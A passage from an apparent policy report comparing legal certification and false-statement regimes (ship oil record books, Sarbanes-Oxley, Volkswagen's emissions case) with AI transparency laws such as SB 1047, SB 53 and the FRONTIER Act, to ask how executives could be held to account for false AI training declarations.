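The offence was therefore complete when the ship arrived with a book that the defendants knew was false, wherever the dumping had happened. Evidence of the dumping still matters because it proves that the entries were false. In *Oil Record Book Violation Cases*, an article for the Coast Guard office that decides civil penalties, Hammond advises colleagues to date the violation from the day the crew presented the book in port. Civil cases do not require proof that the defendant knew the book was false. When Hammond wrote, the maximum civil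 penalty was $40,000 a day for failing to maintain the book but only $8,000 for each false statement.

An AI agreement could borrow this approach to jurisdiction. A country would struggle to prosecute a foreign company for a training run in another country, but it could require a certified training record from any company that wanted to sell a model in its market. Knowingly submitting a false record would then be an offence in the country of sale, even if all the chips were abroad.

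Enforcement would be harder against AI companies than it is against ships. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties for violations*, the government can hold a suspect ship in port until its owner posts a bond, and the ship itself is liable for the fine. The crew are usually aboard too. An AI company could sell access to its model over the internet while its executives stayed in their home country.

### When the company answers for its crew

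Ionia Management, a company based in Greece, managed a Bahamas-flagged tanker called the *Kriton*. The ship's engineers routinely pumped oily waste into the sea through a bypass hose and falsified the record book. In March 2007, they hid the hose from Coast Guard inspectors. The U.S. Department of Justice reported after the trial that the ship's books did not account for at least 968 tons of waste. A jury convicted Ionia on all 18 counts, 13 of them under the pollution act.

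On appeal, Ionia argued that "maintain" only obliged it to keep possession of the book. In *USA v. Ionia Management* (2009), the Second Circuit consulted a dictionary, which defined the word as keeping something in a state of "repair, efficiency, or validity". The judges concluded that a duty to maintain a record plainly meant keeping it reasonably complete and accurate. They added that if ships could carry false books into port, other countries could not report violations to flag states and the treaty's system of accountability would collapse. The Third Circuit took the same view of the duty in 2021, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel's newsletter, *Maritime Litigation Roundup* (2022).

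Ionia also argued that it should not be liable for its crew's actions. The Second Circuit disagreed, because handling waste and recording it were part of the crew's job, and the men had testified that they acted on their supervisors' orders. The jury could infer that the crew wanted to benefit Ionia, since a separator is expensive to run and maintain. Several business groups urged the court to make prosecutors prove that a company lacked an effective system for preventing crime. The court refused, and upheld a fine of $4.9 million.

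The Washington Legal Foundation's *United States v. Ionia Management S.A* (2008) objects to punishing the company for the acts of low-level employees who had broken company policy. A law firm's briefing, reported in The Maritime Executive's *Winston & Strawn*, called the result essentially strict liability, meaning liability without fault. That slightly overstates the ruling, because prosecutors must still prove that someone working for the company knew the oil record book was false, though not that its executives knew.

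Ionia already had a conviction from 2004. While on probation for that offence, it had to send the Coast Guard environmental compliance checklists, and it put false statements in those too. In its judgment in the *Kriton* case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut (2007) allowed Ionia's ships to enter American ports only if they had digital recorders on their separators. It also required a court-appointed official to receive the records every month and take sworn testimony every six months about what they meant. Neither the checklists nor the recorders alone could provide this sworn explanation of the machine records.

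### The *Caribbean Princess*

In August 2013 a newly hired engineer on the cruise ship *Caribbean Princess* learned that colleagues had used a bypass known as a "magic pipe" to dump about 4,227 gallons (16,000 litres) of oily waste some 23 miles off the coast of England. At the same time they had run clean seawater through the ship's monitoring equipment, which created a digital record of a legitimate discharge. The dumping would not have shown up in either the meter readings or the record book.

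The engineer left his job when the ship reached Southampton and reported the discharge to Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency. The chief engineer and the senior first engineer had the pipe removed and told their subordinates to lie, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines To Pay Largest-Ever Criminal Penalty For Deliberate Vessel Pollution*. After the British inquiries, the chief engineer called a sham meeting to look into the allegations. He held up a sign that read "LA is listening", because the control room had a recording device and he thought the company's Los Angeles headquarters might hear them.

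The British agency passed its evidence to the US Coast Guard, including photographs of the pipe in place and of the same spot after it was gone. Coast Guard officers examined the ship when it arrived in New York on 14 September 2013, and some of the crew lied again. In March 2014 investigators boarded the ship in Houston with the company's consent and found another unauthorised valve, which crew members had described to them. The company removed the valve at their request, and there was black oil inside.

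Investigators found much more than the discharge the engineer had reported. Crew on the *Caribbean Princess* had been bypassing its equipment since 2005, one year after the ship entered service. On that ship and four others, crews had also opened a salt-water valve to dilute the waste so that the oil meter's alarm would not sound. Oily water from the engine spaces also went overboard through the system for used washing water.

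On 1 December 2016 Princess Cruise Lines agreed to plead guilty to seven felonies and pay $40 million, a record penalty for deliberate pollution from a ship. The company admitted that its managers ashore had not supervised the crew well enough to prevent or detect the crimes. The chief engineer had told his subordinates that unloading the waste in port was too expensive and that his superintendent ashore would not want to pay for it. His remarks are evidence of pressure from the office, but they do not prove that anyone there ordered the dumping or knew that the record book was false.

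The judge's April 2017 sentence included five years' probation, during which outside auditors and a court-appointed monitor would check ships across the cruise lines of Princess's parent company, Carnival. Carnival secretly sent teams to prepare ships for these independent inspections. In December 2017 the judge ordered it to stop, but it soon began a second undisclosed programme, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines and its Parent Company Plead Guilty*. Staff on two ships also falsified training records.

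Carnival paid another $20 million in 2019. The court ordered its chairman, chief executive and chief financial officer to attend the hearing, where they were asked to pledge personally to correct the company's failings. Like the executives' signatures on the Paris Declaration, the pledge concerned only future conduct.

### Rewards for informants

The engineer who reported the *Caribbean Princess* received $1 million, or 2.5 per cent of the total penalty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Line Ordered to Pay $40 Million for Illegal Dumping*. The pollution act allows a court to pay up to half of a criminal fine to the person whose information led to the conviction, and the government can pay out the same share of a civil penalty. On a fine of $1.75 million, an informant could receive up to $875,000, a very large sum for most sailors.

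Courts have discretion over rewards, and an informant whose story leads to no conviction receives no share of a criminal fine. That gives sailors a reason to collect evidence that inspectors can check. Photographs also help answer defence lawyers' objection that a witness who hopes for a reward may exaggerate. In the case of the tanker *PS Dream*, two related companies agreed to pay $2 million. The evidence came partly from two whistleblowers aboard and included video, Newsday reported.

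Rewards do not protect informants from retaliation by colleagues. A crew member on the bulk carrier *Gannet Bulker* first reported illegal dumping on social media and suffered retaliation, according to The Maritime Executive's *Ship Manager Pleads Guilty and Agrees to $1.75M Fine in MARPOL Case* (2025). The Princess engineer had left his ship before he went to the authorities.

### Who is convicted

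The Justice Department prosecuted about 80 shipowners and managers and 59 crew members for MARPOL offences between 2003 and 2008, according to the insurer West P&I. Crew members therefore made up about two-fifths of the defendants. Prosecutors have continued to bring such cases since then.

In July 2025 Connecticut-based Eagle Ship Management pleaded guilty over the *Gannet Bulker* and agreed to a $1.75 million fine. Insurance Journal's *Ship Manager Pleads Guilty to Dumping Oily Water Off Coast* (2025) reports that the ship's chief engineer had received a prison sentence of a year and a day in a separate case. In August 2025 V. Ships Norway pleaded guilty to leaving discharges from the tanker *Swift Winchester* out of the record book. It received a $2 million fine and four years' probation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. V. Ships Norway, A.S*.

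The most recent case involves the container ship *MSC Samira III*. Its engineers first pumped oily water overboard through the sewage tank and later ran fresh water through the oil meter to falsify its readings. The Coast Guard detained the ship in Philadelphia for three days in January 2025 over oil in the engine room and other faults, but discovered the illegal discharges only when it returned later that month. The Maritime Executive's *MSC Shipmanagement and HK Shipowner Plead Guilty in MARPOL Case* reports that the crew had presented false record books on both visits. On 8 September, Schuler (2026) reported the combined fine for the manager and the owner in *MSC Shipmanagement Fined $1.75 Million Over Illegal Oily Waste Discharges*. The second engineer also pleaded guilty.

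Captains are sometimes convicted as well. The captain of the tanker *Galissas* pleaded guilty, as did the chief engineer and the company that operated the ship, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the conviction of a surveyor, a person who inspects ships and certifies that they meet the rules. The court found no earlier case in which prosecutors had used this part of the act against a surveyor. None of the people convicted in these cases was an executive ashore.

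### Engineers, witnesses and the law of the sea

That pattern supports the complaint that the people who sign the book take the blame for savings that benefit their employer. Denys Korotkiy, chief engineer of the cargo ship *Donald*, made a related argument to the Ninth Circuit after a jury convicted him of obstruction and of failing to maintain an accurate record book. He argued that only masters should face the record-book charge, because the regulation makes them responsible for maintaining the book. The court rejected his appeal in *USA v. Korotkiy* (2024). Schuler (2023), in *Chief Engineer Sentenced to Prison Over Illegal Dumping, Obstruction of Justice*, reports that Korotkiy was sentenced to twelve months and a day in prison.

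In 2016, however, the Fifth Circuit overturned Fafalios's conviction on the record-book charge because he was the chief engineer and the duty to maintain the book belonged to the master. Prosecutors can sometimes avoid this problem by charging an engineer with aiding and abetting the offence, as they did with Jho. An AI agreement could avoid it more simply by stating what each signer is responsible for. The engineer who ran a training job could certify its entry in the log, and a named executive could certify that the log was complete. Courts would still have to decide what the executive knew, as they do in cases about company accounts.

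Prosecutions also burden sailors who have done nothing wrong. The witnesses are often foreign crew members, who may be left in the United States without support while a case continues. The government's Abandoned Seafarers Fund can pay for their support. Penalties under the pollution act go into the fund if the court does not award them to an informant, and $1 million of the Princess penalty went there. Even with the fund, a sailor who expects to be stranded far from home has a reason to tell inspectors that he saw nothing.

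The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows only fines for most pollution offences in the territorial sea. This limit is a more serious obstacle for countries that want to copy the American approach. The United States has not ratified the convention, so the limit could bind it only as customary law. Judge Garza assumed for the sake of argument that the limit applied and still found that it did not cover false records in port. He also noted that the convention lets port states bring proceedings over some discharges on the high seas. Courts in countries that have ratified the convention could read it differently, and might allow a fine for a false record book but not a prison sentence.

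## Corporate accounts and car emissions: who signed and who knew

American law requires the two most senior officers of every publicly traded company to sign its accounts, whereas nobody in a shipping company's offices signs the oil record book. Congress imposed this duty in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after large accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under the act, had certified accounts that were badly wrong, but a jury acquitted him.

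Volkswagen's applications to sell diesel cars in the United States also included a signed statement. Prosecutors had evidence from nearly a decade of emails and meetings, and courts in two countries have convicted engineers and managers.

### Two certifications for one set of accounts

Sarbanes-Oxley requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to each make two separate certifications. Under section 302, they state that they have reviewed the annual or quarterly report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission. They also vouch for the internal controls that produce the figures, as *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* explains. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, enforces section 302 through civil proceedings.

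Section 906 adds a shorter certification with criminal penalties. The officers certify that the report "fairly presents, in all material respects" the company's financial position and results, according to the Federalist Society's *Memorandum Concerning Criminal Penalties of Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Statute*. Like the certification for foreign investment reviews, this one has no qualifier about the signer's knowledge. Knowledge matters only for the penalties, which FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* gives:

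| What prosecutors must prove | Maximum fine | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| The officer certified the report knowing that it did not meet the requirements | $1 million | 10 years |
| The officer had the same knowledge and certified it wilfully | $5 million | 20 years |

"Wilfully" usually means the officer knew he was breaking the law. The two offences are hard to tell apart in practice, because few executives who know their accounts are false could believe that certifying them is legal. An officer who did not know the accounts were false has committed neither offence, however careless he was.

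### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

HealthSouth, based in Birmingham, Alabama, ran a chain of rehabilitation hospitals. Over about six years, its staff entered fake revenue in the books and altered other records to match, inflating earnings by roughly $2.7 billion. The SEC sued the company and its CEO, Scrushy, in March 2003, and prosecutors charged him that November, according to The Seattle Times' *Timeline of case against former HealthSouth CEO Scrushy* (2005).

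Fifteen former HealthSouth executives had pleaded guilty by the end of Richard Scrushy's trial (PBS, *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges*). They included all five of the company's former finance chiefs, who testified that Scrushy had led the scheme (Reeves, *Scrushy acquitted on all counts in HealthSouth fraud*). Some of the guilty pleas were for falsely certifying financial information, so the certifications helped convict people who confessed.

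They may also have helped to expose the fraud. A case study from the University of Wollongong credits the finance chief Weston Smith with revealing its full extent, and says he had the new Sarbanes-Oxley penalties in mind. But he had also realised the fraud was about to come out anyway, so it is hard to know how much the penalties influenced him.

CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted* reported that many people had considered the case against Scrushy among the strongest of its kind. His defence was that his subordinates had inflated the share price for their own gain and then turned on him to save themselves. He did not testify. On 28 June 2005, after 21 days of deliberations, the jury acquitted him of all 36 remaining counts, including false corporate reporting. In a statement that the judge read out, the jurors said the government's case lacked substantial evidence and its witnesses lacked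 credibility (American Medical News (2005)).

Scrushy's signature tied him to the accounts, and the finance chiefs' confessions left little doubt that the accounts were false, so the remaining question was whether he knew. The five finance chiefs could tell the jury, but all had pleaded guilty and hoped for lighter sentences. EBSCO's *HealthSouth scandal* says that prosecutors had no independent evidence tying him to the fraud. One finance chief, William Owens, had secretly recorded conversations with Scrushy for the FBI, but the defence argued that the recordings were consistent with innocence. Five witnesses with the same motive to lie corroborate each other less well than unconnected witnesses. A written order from Scrushy to falsify the accounts would have been far more persuasive.

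Scrushy's prominence in Birmingham, where he was tried, may also have influenced the verdict, as some observers thought at the time. One acquittal is a poor basis for judging the whole statute.

Scrushy settled the SEC's civil claims for $81 million in 2007, and a court held him liable for $2.88 billion two years later, according to JURIST's *Former HealthSouth CEO found liable for $2.88 billion* (2009). Plaintiffs in a civil case generally have to show only that their claim is more likely true than not.

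### Statements from the managers below

In a practice called sub-certification, many companies ask managers to sign internal statements about their own part of the accounts before the top officers certify the whole. It became one way executives tried to protect themselves under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Defence lawyers quickly began giving advice on the subject, and Business Crimes Bulletin's *How CEOs, CFOs Can Avoid Criminal Exposure Under Sarbanes-Oxley Certification Provisions* (2002) appeared within three months of the act.

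Suppose a company has 30 divisions. In January, each division's finance manager signs a statement that the division's figures are accurate, apart from any exceptions listed. Twenty-nine managers list none. The thirtieth writes that $40 million of her division's revenue has no supporting invoices, and that she told the company's finance chief on 9 January. In February, the chief executive certifies accounts that still include the $40 million.

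Investigators can ask the finance chief what he did about that warning and search for emails in which he passed it on. If the chief executive initialled the manager's statement, prosecutors have a document linking him to the problem before he signed the certification. The manager also wrote her statement before she had any reason to seek a plea bargain, whereas the HealthSouth finance chiefs all had such a reason by the time they testified.

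If she had instead signed without noting the exception, the chief executive would have had 30 signed assurances that the accounts were right. That is a good defence for an executive who did not know the accounts were wrong, but it also helps one who knew and had privately told her to leave the exception out, because she would then be the obvious suspect. Sub-certification at HealthSouth might therefore have helped Scrushy, since the finance chiefs who would have organised it were part of the fraud.

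Internal statements that only have a box marked "no exceptions" mostly provide assurances for the person at the top. They would do more to establish who knew what if each manager also had to list the figures she supplied, the concerns she raised and the name of the person she told. In an AI company, the manager of each computing cluster could sign for the operations used there. The company could lodge copies with the regulator before the chief executive certified the total, so that nobody could later replace an awkward statement with a clean one.

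### How often officials use the certifications

Nobody appears to have published a count of section 906 prosecutions. The best available figures are for the civil certification under section 302. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle* (2025), law professor Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg report that the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions against chief executives and chief financial officers under its certification rule from 2020 to 2024. The SEC filed 1,367 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 alone.

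Even those few cases seldom depended on the certification. The SEC usually adds a false-certification claim to a fraud claim. In more than 20 years it has apparently brought only one case that alleged a knowingly false certification and nothing else. It has never brought a standalone case over a negligent certification, although the rule also covers negligent officers. Most of the officers it pursued worked for small companies. The Steinbergs regard this enforcement record as a deliberate policy choice and a failure to do what Congress intended.

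Another explanation is that certification charges add little to a fraud case. If prosecutors can prove that an officer knew the accounts were false, they can often also prove fraud against investors. The low numbers could also mean that certification made executives more careful, though enforcement statistics cannot show whether it did.

A false AI declaration might be different, because a company could hide a forbidden training run without defrauding any investor. The false certification might then be the main offence available, and prosecutors would have more reason to charge it.

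One proposed remedy is to weaken the knowledge requirement. *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* argues for criminalising recklessness, which broadly means consciously ignoring a serious risk that the report is false. That would make it more dangerous for an executive to avoid asking questions. The main objection is that honest executives could also be prosecuted over inherently uncertain figures, and might respond by refusing to sign or by qualifying every number.

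### What Volkswagen told American regulators

A carmaker cannot sell a new model in the United States without a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to the EPA, the carmaker must apply for each model year and show that representative test vehicles meet the emission standards. An authorised representative signs the application, which includes laboratory results for nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful exhaust gases, and a detailed description of every device, including software, that changes how the emission controls work. A device that weakens the controls in normal driving without a permitted justification is a "defeat device", and the EPA will not certify a car that has one.

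Volkswagen submitted a signed statement with its applications. It said that the emission controls would not, "to the best of the Volkswagen Group's information and belief", cause an unreasonable risk to public health beyond what the standards allowed, and that the company had tested all vehicles according to good engineering practice. The US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, in which Volkswagen later admitted its crimes, reproduces the statement.

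The qualifier in Volkswagen's statement referred to what the group believed, while a similar one in American chemical declarations refers to what the signing official believes. A representative could sign Volkswagen's statement without saying anything about his own knowledge, so it is a weak model for a personal certification.

The laboratory results in the applications could be accurate. The cars' software recognised the EPA's published test, in which a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds, and switched the emission controls to a mode that met the limit. On the road, it switched to a mode that made the controls much less effective. The applications were false because they left out the software and presented the cars as compliant. In nuclear inspectors' terms, the declared measurements could be correct, but the declaration was incomplete.

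The rules required Volkswagen to describe every such device, so it could not treat leaving one out as mere silence. The Clean Air Act makes it a crime to knowingly omit material information from a required document or put a false statement or certification in one.

### From a road test to an admission

In March 2014 some Volkswagen employees learned the results of a West Virginia University study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. The researchers measured emissions from three diesel cars on the road and compared them with standard laboratory test results. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens with 2.0-litre engines, emitted up to about 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx) on the road. The third, from another manufacturer, emitted far less.

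The study found a discrepancy but did not identify its cause. Over the next 17 months, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), which certifies cars for sale in the state, worked with the EPA to find it. CARB asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions and ran more tests of its own. Volkswagen's managers had already decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. On 1 October 2014, their staff gave CARB several false explanations, including driving patterns and technical problems.

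Explanations like these can be checked. If hard driving were the cause, other makers' cars should have had similar results on the same roads. An ordinary mechanical fault should have raised emissions in the laboratory too. A software error should have disappeared once the company corrected it. In about 2014, Volkswagen offered an update that it said would improve the cars, but the update helped them detect a test by checking whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, which nobody does when a car is on rollers. None of the company's explanations or repairs accounted for the gap.

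Regulators threatened to withhold certification for Volkswagen's 2016 models, which the company could not sell without it. They did not need to prove that Volkswagen was lying. As with the IAEA's Board of Governors, it was enough that they could not confirm compliance. The EPA later refused to certify the 2016 diesel cars, which stopped their sale (Congressional Research Service, 2016).

On 18 August 2015 Volkswagen managers approved a script that kept the software secret for a meeting with CARB. The next day an employee ignored the script and told CARB that some of the cars treated their emissions differently in the laboratory than on the road. The company formally admitted to the defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA announced the violation on 18 September.

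That admission covered only the 2.0-litre engines. In March 2015 staff from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, had told CARB that the group's 3.0-litre engines did not have the same problem, and CARB had approved the new models the next day. When the EPA accused Volkswagen over those engines on 2 November, the company publicly denied the accusation. On 19 November Audi conceded that the engines also had a defeat device. Iraq's first admission about its biological weapons was also partial, and in both cases investigators would have missed much of the truth if they had treated the first admission as complete.

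### Proof that managers knew

The road tests could not show who had known about the software. For that, investigators relied on emails, accounts of meetings and people who had taken part. Volkswagen's plea agreement describes the evidence in unusual detail:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2006 | An engineer emailed colleagues that a function in Audi's software was "pure" test-beating and absolutely could not be used in the American cars in that form |
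| November 2006 | Staff briefed a head of engine development on the software. He told them to continue and, in substance, not to get caught |
| October 2007 | The next head of the department let the project proceed, knowing that the cars could pass only with the software |
| July 2012 | Engineers explained the software to two senior managers, who told them to destroy the document they had used |
| April 2014 | Staff presented the road-test results to a quality manager, along with the fines that the company could face if regulators found the software |

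The false certifications were hard to blame on a misunderstanding because engineers had objected before the first cars went on sale, and managers had overruled them.

As the company prepared to confess, about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents. An in-house lawyer had told engineers that an order to preserve records was coming and that they should check what they had, which several took as a hint to delete. Volkswagen later recovered many of the files. The deletions were themselves a crime, and they suggested that the employees understood how damaging the documents were.

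In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars by means of false statements. It also agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The import charge concerned unsigned labels on the engines stating that the cars met the emission rules. The conspiracy charge covered the signed applications, because one aim of the conspiracy was to make false statements under the Clean Air Act.

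It was well established that HealthSouth's accounts and Volkswagen's applications were false, but the evidence of who knew was much stronger at Volkswagen. Scrushy's jury had to decide whether to believe those of his colleagues who had made deals with prosecutors. At Volkswagen, investigators could check what witnesses told them against engineers' emails and other records, some of them nine years old by the time the company confessed.

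Volkswagen accepted the facts in the agreement as a company, so an individual defendant could still dispute them. The managers described in the agreement all ranked below the management board, so their knowledge did not establish what the chief executive knew.

### Who went to prison

James Liang, an engineer, moved to the United States in 2008 to help launch the diesel cars. Courthouse News reported that he admitted attending a meeting where his colleagues misled regulators about the emissions. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2016, and a federal judge in Detroit sentenced him in August 2017 to 40 months in prison and a $200,000 fine.

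Oliver Schmidt was responsible for the company's dealings with American regulators when the road-test results came out, according to Automotive Fleet. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to violating the Clean Air Act. In December 2017 the same court sentenced him to seven years and fined him $400,000. His sentence was more than twice as long as Liang's. Liang had helped develop the software but had also agreed to cooperate with prosecutors.

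German prosecutors have concentrated on fraud against car buyers, a charge that does not depend on the American certifications. In May 2025 the regional court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers after a trial of almost four years. Jens Hadler, who had led diesel-engine development, received four and a half years in prison, and the engineer Hanno Jelden two years and seven months (Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025)). The other two received suspended sentences. The most senior of the four, a former member of the Volkswagen brand's board, received the shortest term, 15 months, suspended.

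All four convictions are still under appeal. The defendants see themselves as scapegoats, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Prozess zum VW-Dieselskandal verzögert* (November 2026). A trial of six more former managers and employees opened on 24 November. Prosecutors accuse them of knowing about the software and failing to stop production. The court has scheduled hearings until December 2028 (Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*).

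Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive until the scandal broke, faces German charges of fraud and market manipulation and denies criminal responsibility. The court separated his case from the first trial because of his health. On 1 July 2025 it provisionally terminated the proceedings because he was unfit to stand trial, but it could resume them if he recovers, according to The Week's *German court suspends diesel scandal trial of former Volkswagen CEO Winterkorn* (2025). The case was still suspended in November 2026, more than eleven years after the company's admission, and no criminal court has decided what he knew.

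## AI laws and pledges: whose statements can already be punished

AI companies already have to publish statements about their models, and regulators in some places can fine them if those statements are false. None of the main American or European AI laws requires an executive to sign such a statement under criminal penalty. A 2024 California bill would have required this, but its author removed the criminal penalty before the legislature passed it.

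### The perjury clause in SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety precautions, including building the means to shut a model down completely. *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a copy of the April text, contains the clause most like an executive certification. Each year the developer would have had to certify its compliance "under penalty of perjury", in a document signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* explains that the Frontier Model Division, a new state body, would have reviewed these annual reports.

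The chief technology officer was a better choice of signer than the one in the foreign investment rule, because that officer could hardly claim to know nothing about training models. But the officer had to certify compliance with safety duties, which prosecutors would find harder to disprove than a compute total because compliance is partly a matter of judgement. Until August, the bill asked companies for "reasonable assurance" of safety, and two honest engineers could disagree about whether a company had provided it.

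Opponents seized on the word "perjury". Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, argued that software developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their products. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* treats that claim as a misrepresentation. California's perjury law supports Brookings, because perjury requires a person to wilfully state as true something material that he knows is false. An officer who honestly underestimated a model's dangers would have committed no crime, although he might still have been investigated.

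Wiener nevertheless gave way and announced amendments on 15 August. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists amended versions dated 19 and 22 August. According to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), a false statement to the authorities would now bring only civil penalties, a change that addressed concerns that prosecutors might misuse criminal ones. The chief technology officer or a more senior officer would still have to sign an annual statement of compliance. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* notes that such statements lack the legal weight of disclosures made under threat of perjury.

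The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes the change a little differently, stating that the statements would follow existing law on false documents submitted to a public agency. A signer who lied might therefore still have faced prosecution under California's general laws on false filings. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no court considered the question.

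### State laws and European fines

California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. All of them must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The largest must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of a company's models or how it manages them. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own framework. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million from them per violation. The law does not require anyone to sign a company's documents, and it sets no penalty for individuals.

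The attorney general does not have to prove that the company knew its statement was false. The company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless company could still be fined. This is a lower standard of proof than the Sarbanes-Oxley offence requires, and it is easier to justify when the penalty is a fine on a company.

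New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also lets the state sue large developers over false statements. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has followed with SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute, describes the New York and Illinois frameworks as similar to and inspired by SB 53.

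Ziosi and colleagues call California's approach "trust but verify". Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the claims. More than a year after SB 53 passed, they describe California as still beginning to implement it. They discuss which companies the law should cover, how detailed the published frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. They also want the state to get better at evaluating models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Enforcing the rule on false statements depends on that work, because the attorney general cannot sue over a claim without evidence that it is false.

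The European Union can impose much larger fines under its AI Act. If a provider of a general-purpose AI model gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request, the European Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could have to pay €300 million. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. For other kinds of AI system, national authorities can fine companies up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover for a misleading reply.

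The European rule covers incomplete answers as well as incorrect ones. But an answer only has to be complete for the question asked, so if the Commission asks about one model, the provider can leave out another without breaking the rule.

### Who would sign under the FRONTIER Act

A broader proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is before Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) that the sponsors drew it from a longer bill, the Great American AI Act.

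The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification.

Its duties increase with a company's size. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A "very large" one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. The bill treats false statements differently from one document to the next:

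| Document | Who makes it | When a false statement breaks the bill's rules | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report on each new model | The developer | It knowingly states something inaccurate or conveys a false impression | Up to $1 million per violation, counted daily |
| Registration with the Commerce Department | A large developer | The information is false, whether or not the company knew | $10,000 a day |
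| Annual audit of whether the developer follows its own safety framework | An outside auditor; the lead auditor signs | No specific rule | None specified |
| Assessment of whether the safety measures are adequate, at least every six months | A licensed outside assessor; its lead partner signs | The assessor knowingly makes a material misrepresentation or omission | Loss of licence |
| Reply to that assessment | A very large developer | It contains a material misrepresentation or omission, whether or not the company knew | Up to $1 million per violation, counted daily |

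The bill exempts statements in transparency reports that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption adds little, because a company that knowingly makes an inaccurate statement is seldom acting in good faith. The bill has no specific false-statement rule for incident reports or for the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers must send to the Commerce Department, normally every three months.

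Only outsiders provide signed certifications, and no executive of the developer has to certify anything. The assessor's lead partner certifies that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, and that the firm is qualified and free of conflicts of interest. The lead auditor certifies the results of the audit. The auditor must also examine how the company assigns senior staff responsibility for its safety framework, so the audit report could help investigators work out whom to question.

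Under the bill, people could go to prison for disobeying a government order, but not for lying. The Secretary of Commerce could order a company to stop developing or using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Anyone who wilfully broke such an order or directed others to break it could face ten years in prison and a $1 million fine.

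An executive who falsified test results to avoid such an order would not have committed that offence, so prosecutors would have to use section 1001, which carries half the maximum prison term. American chemical weapons law has the opposite balance.

### Would section 1001 still reach a person?

The bill would leave section 1001 in place and make it easier to apply. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have authority over developers' reports, which should satisfy the section's jurisdiction element. Companies would send incident reports and registration statements directly to that office. They would usually publish transparency reports on their own websites instead, but on the Sixth Circuit's broad reading, those should also satisfy the jurisdiction element.

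Identifying the person responsible would be harder. Suppose a transparency report states that a model gave no useful help with biological weapons, although internal tests had found that it did. A safety researcher ran the tests, a manager summarised them, a lawyer edited the summary and a vice-president approved publication. Each could say that someone else chose the final wording. Prosecutors could still charge whoever knowingly caused the false report, but without a signature they would need drafts and messages to show who that was.

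The outside auditor is easier to identify. A lead auditor who knowingly certified false results would be in a similar position to the ship surveyor whose conviction the Eleventh Circuit upheld. If a company employee deceived the auditor with invented records, prosecutors could try to charge the employee instead.

The bill might also weaken the rules on false statements. It would stop states from requiring AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of laws the bill targets. California's rule applies to any statement a company makes about catastrophic risk, including one in an interview or a blog post, whereas the federal rule against knowingly inaccurate statements covers only transparency reports. States could keep laws that do not single out AI developers,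 such as those against fraud.

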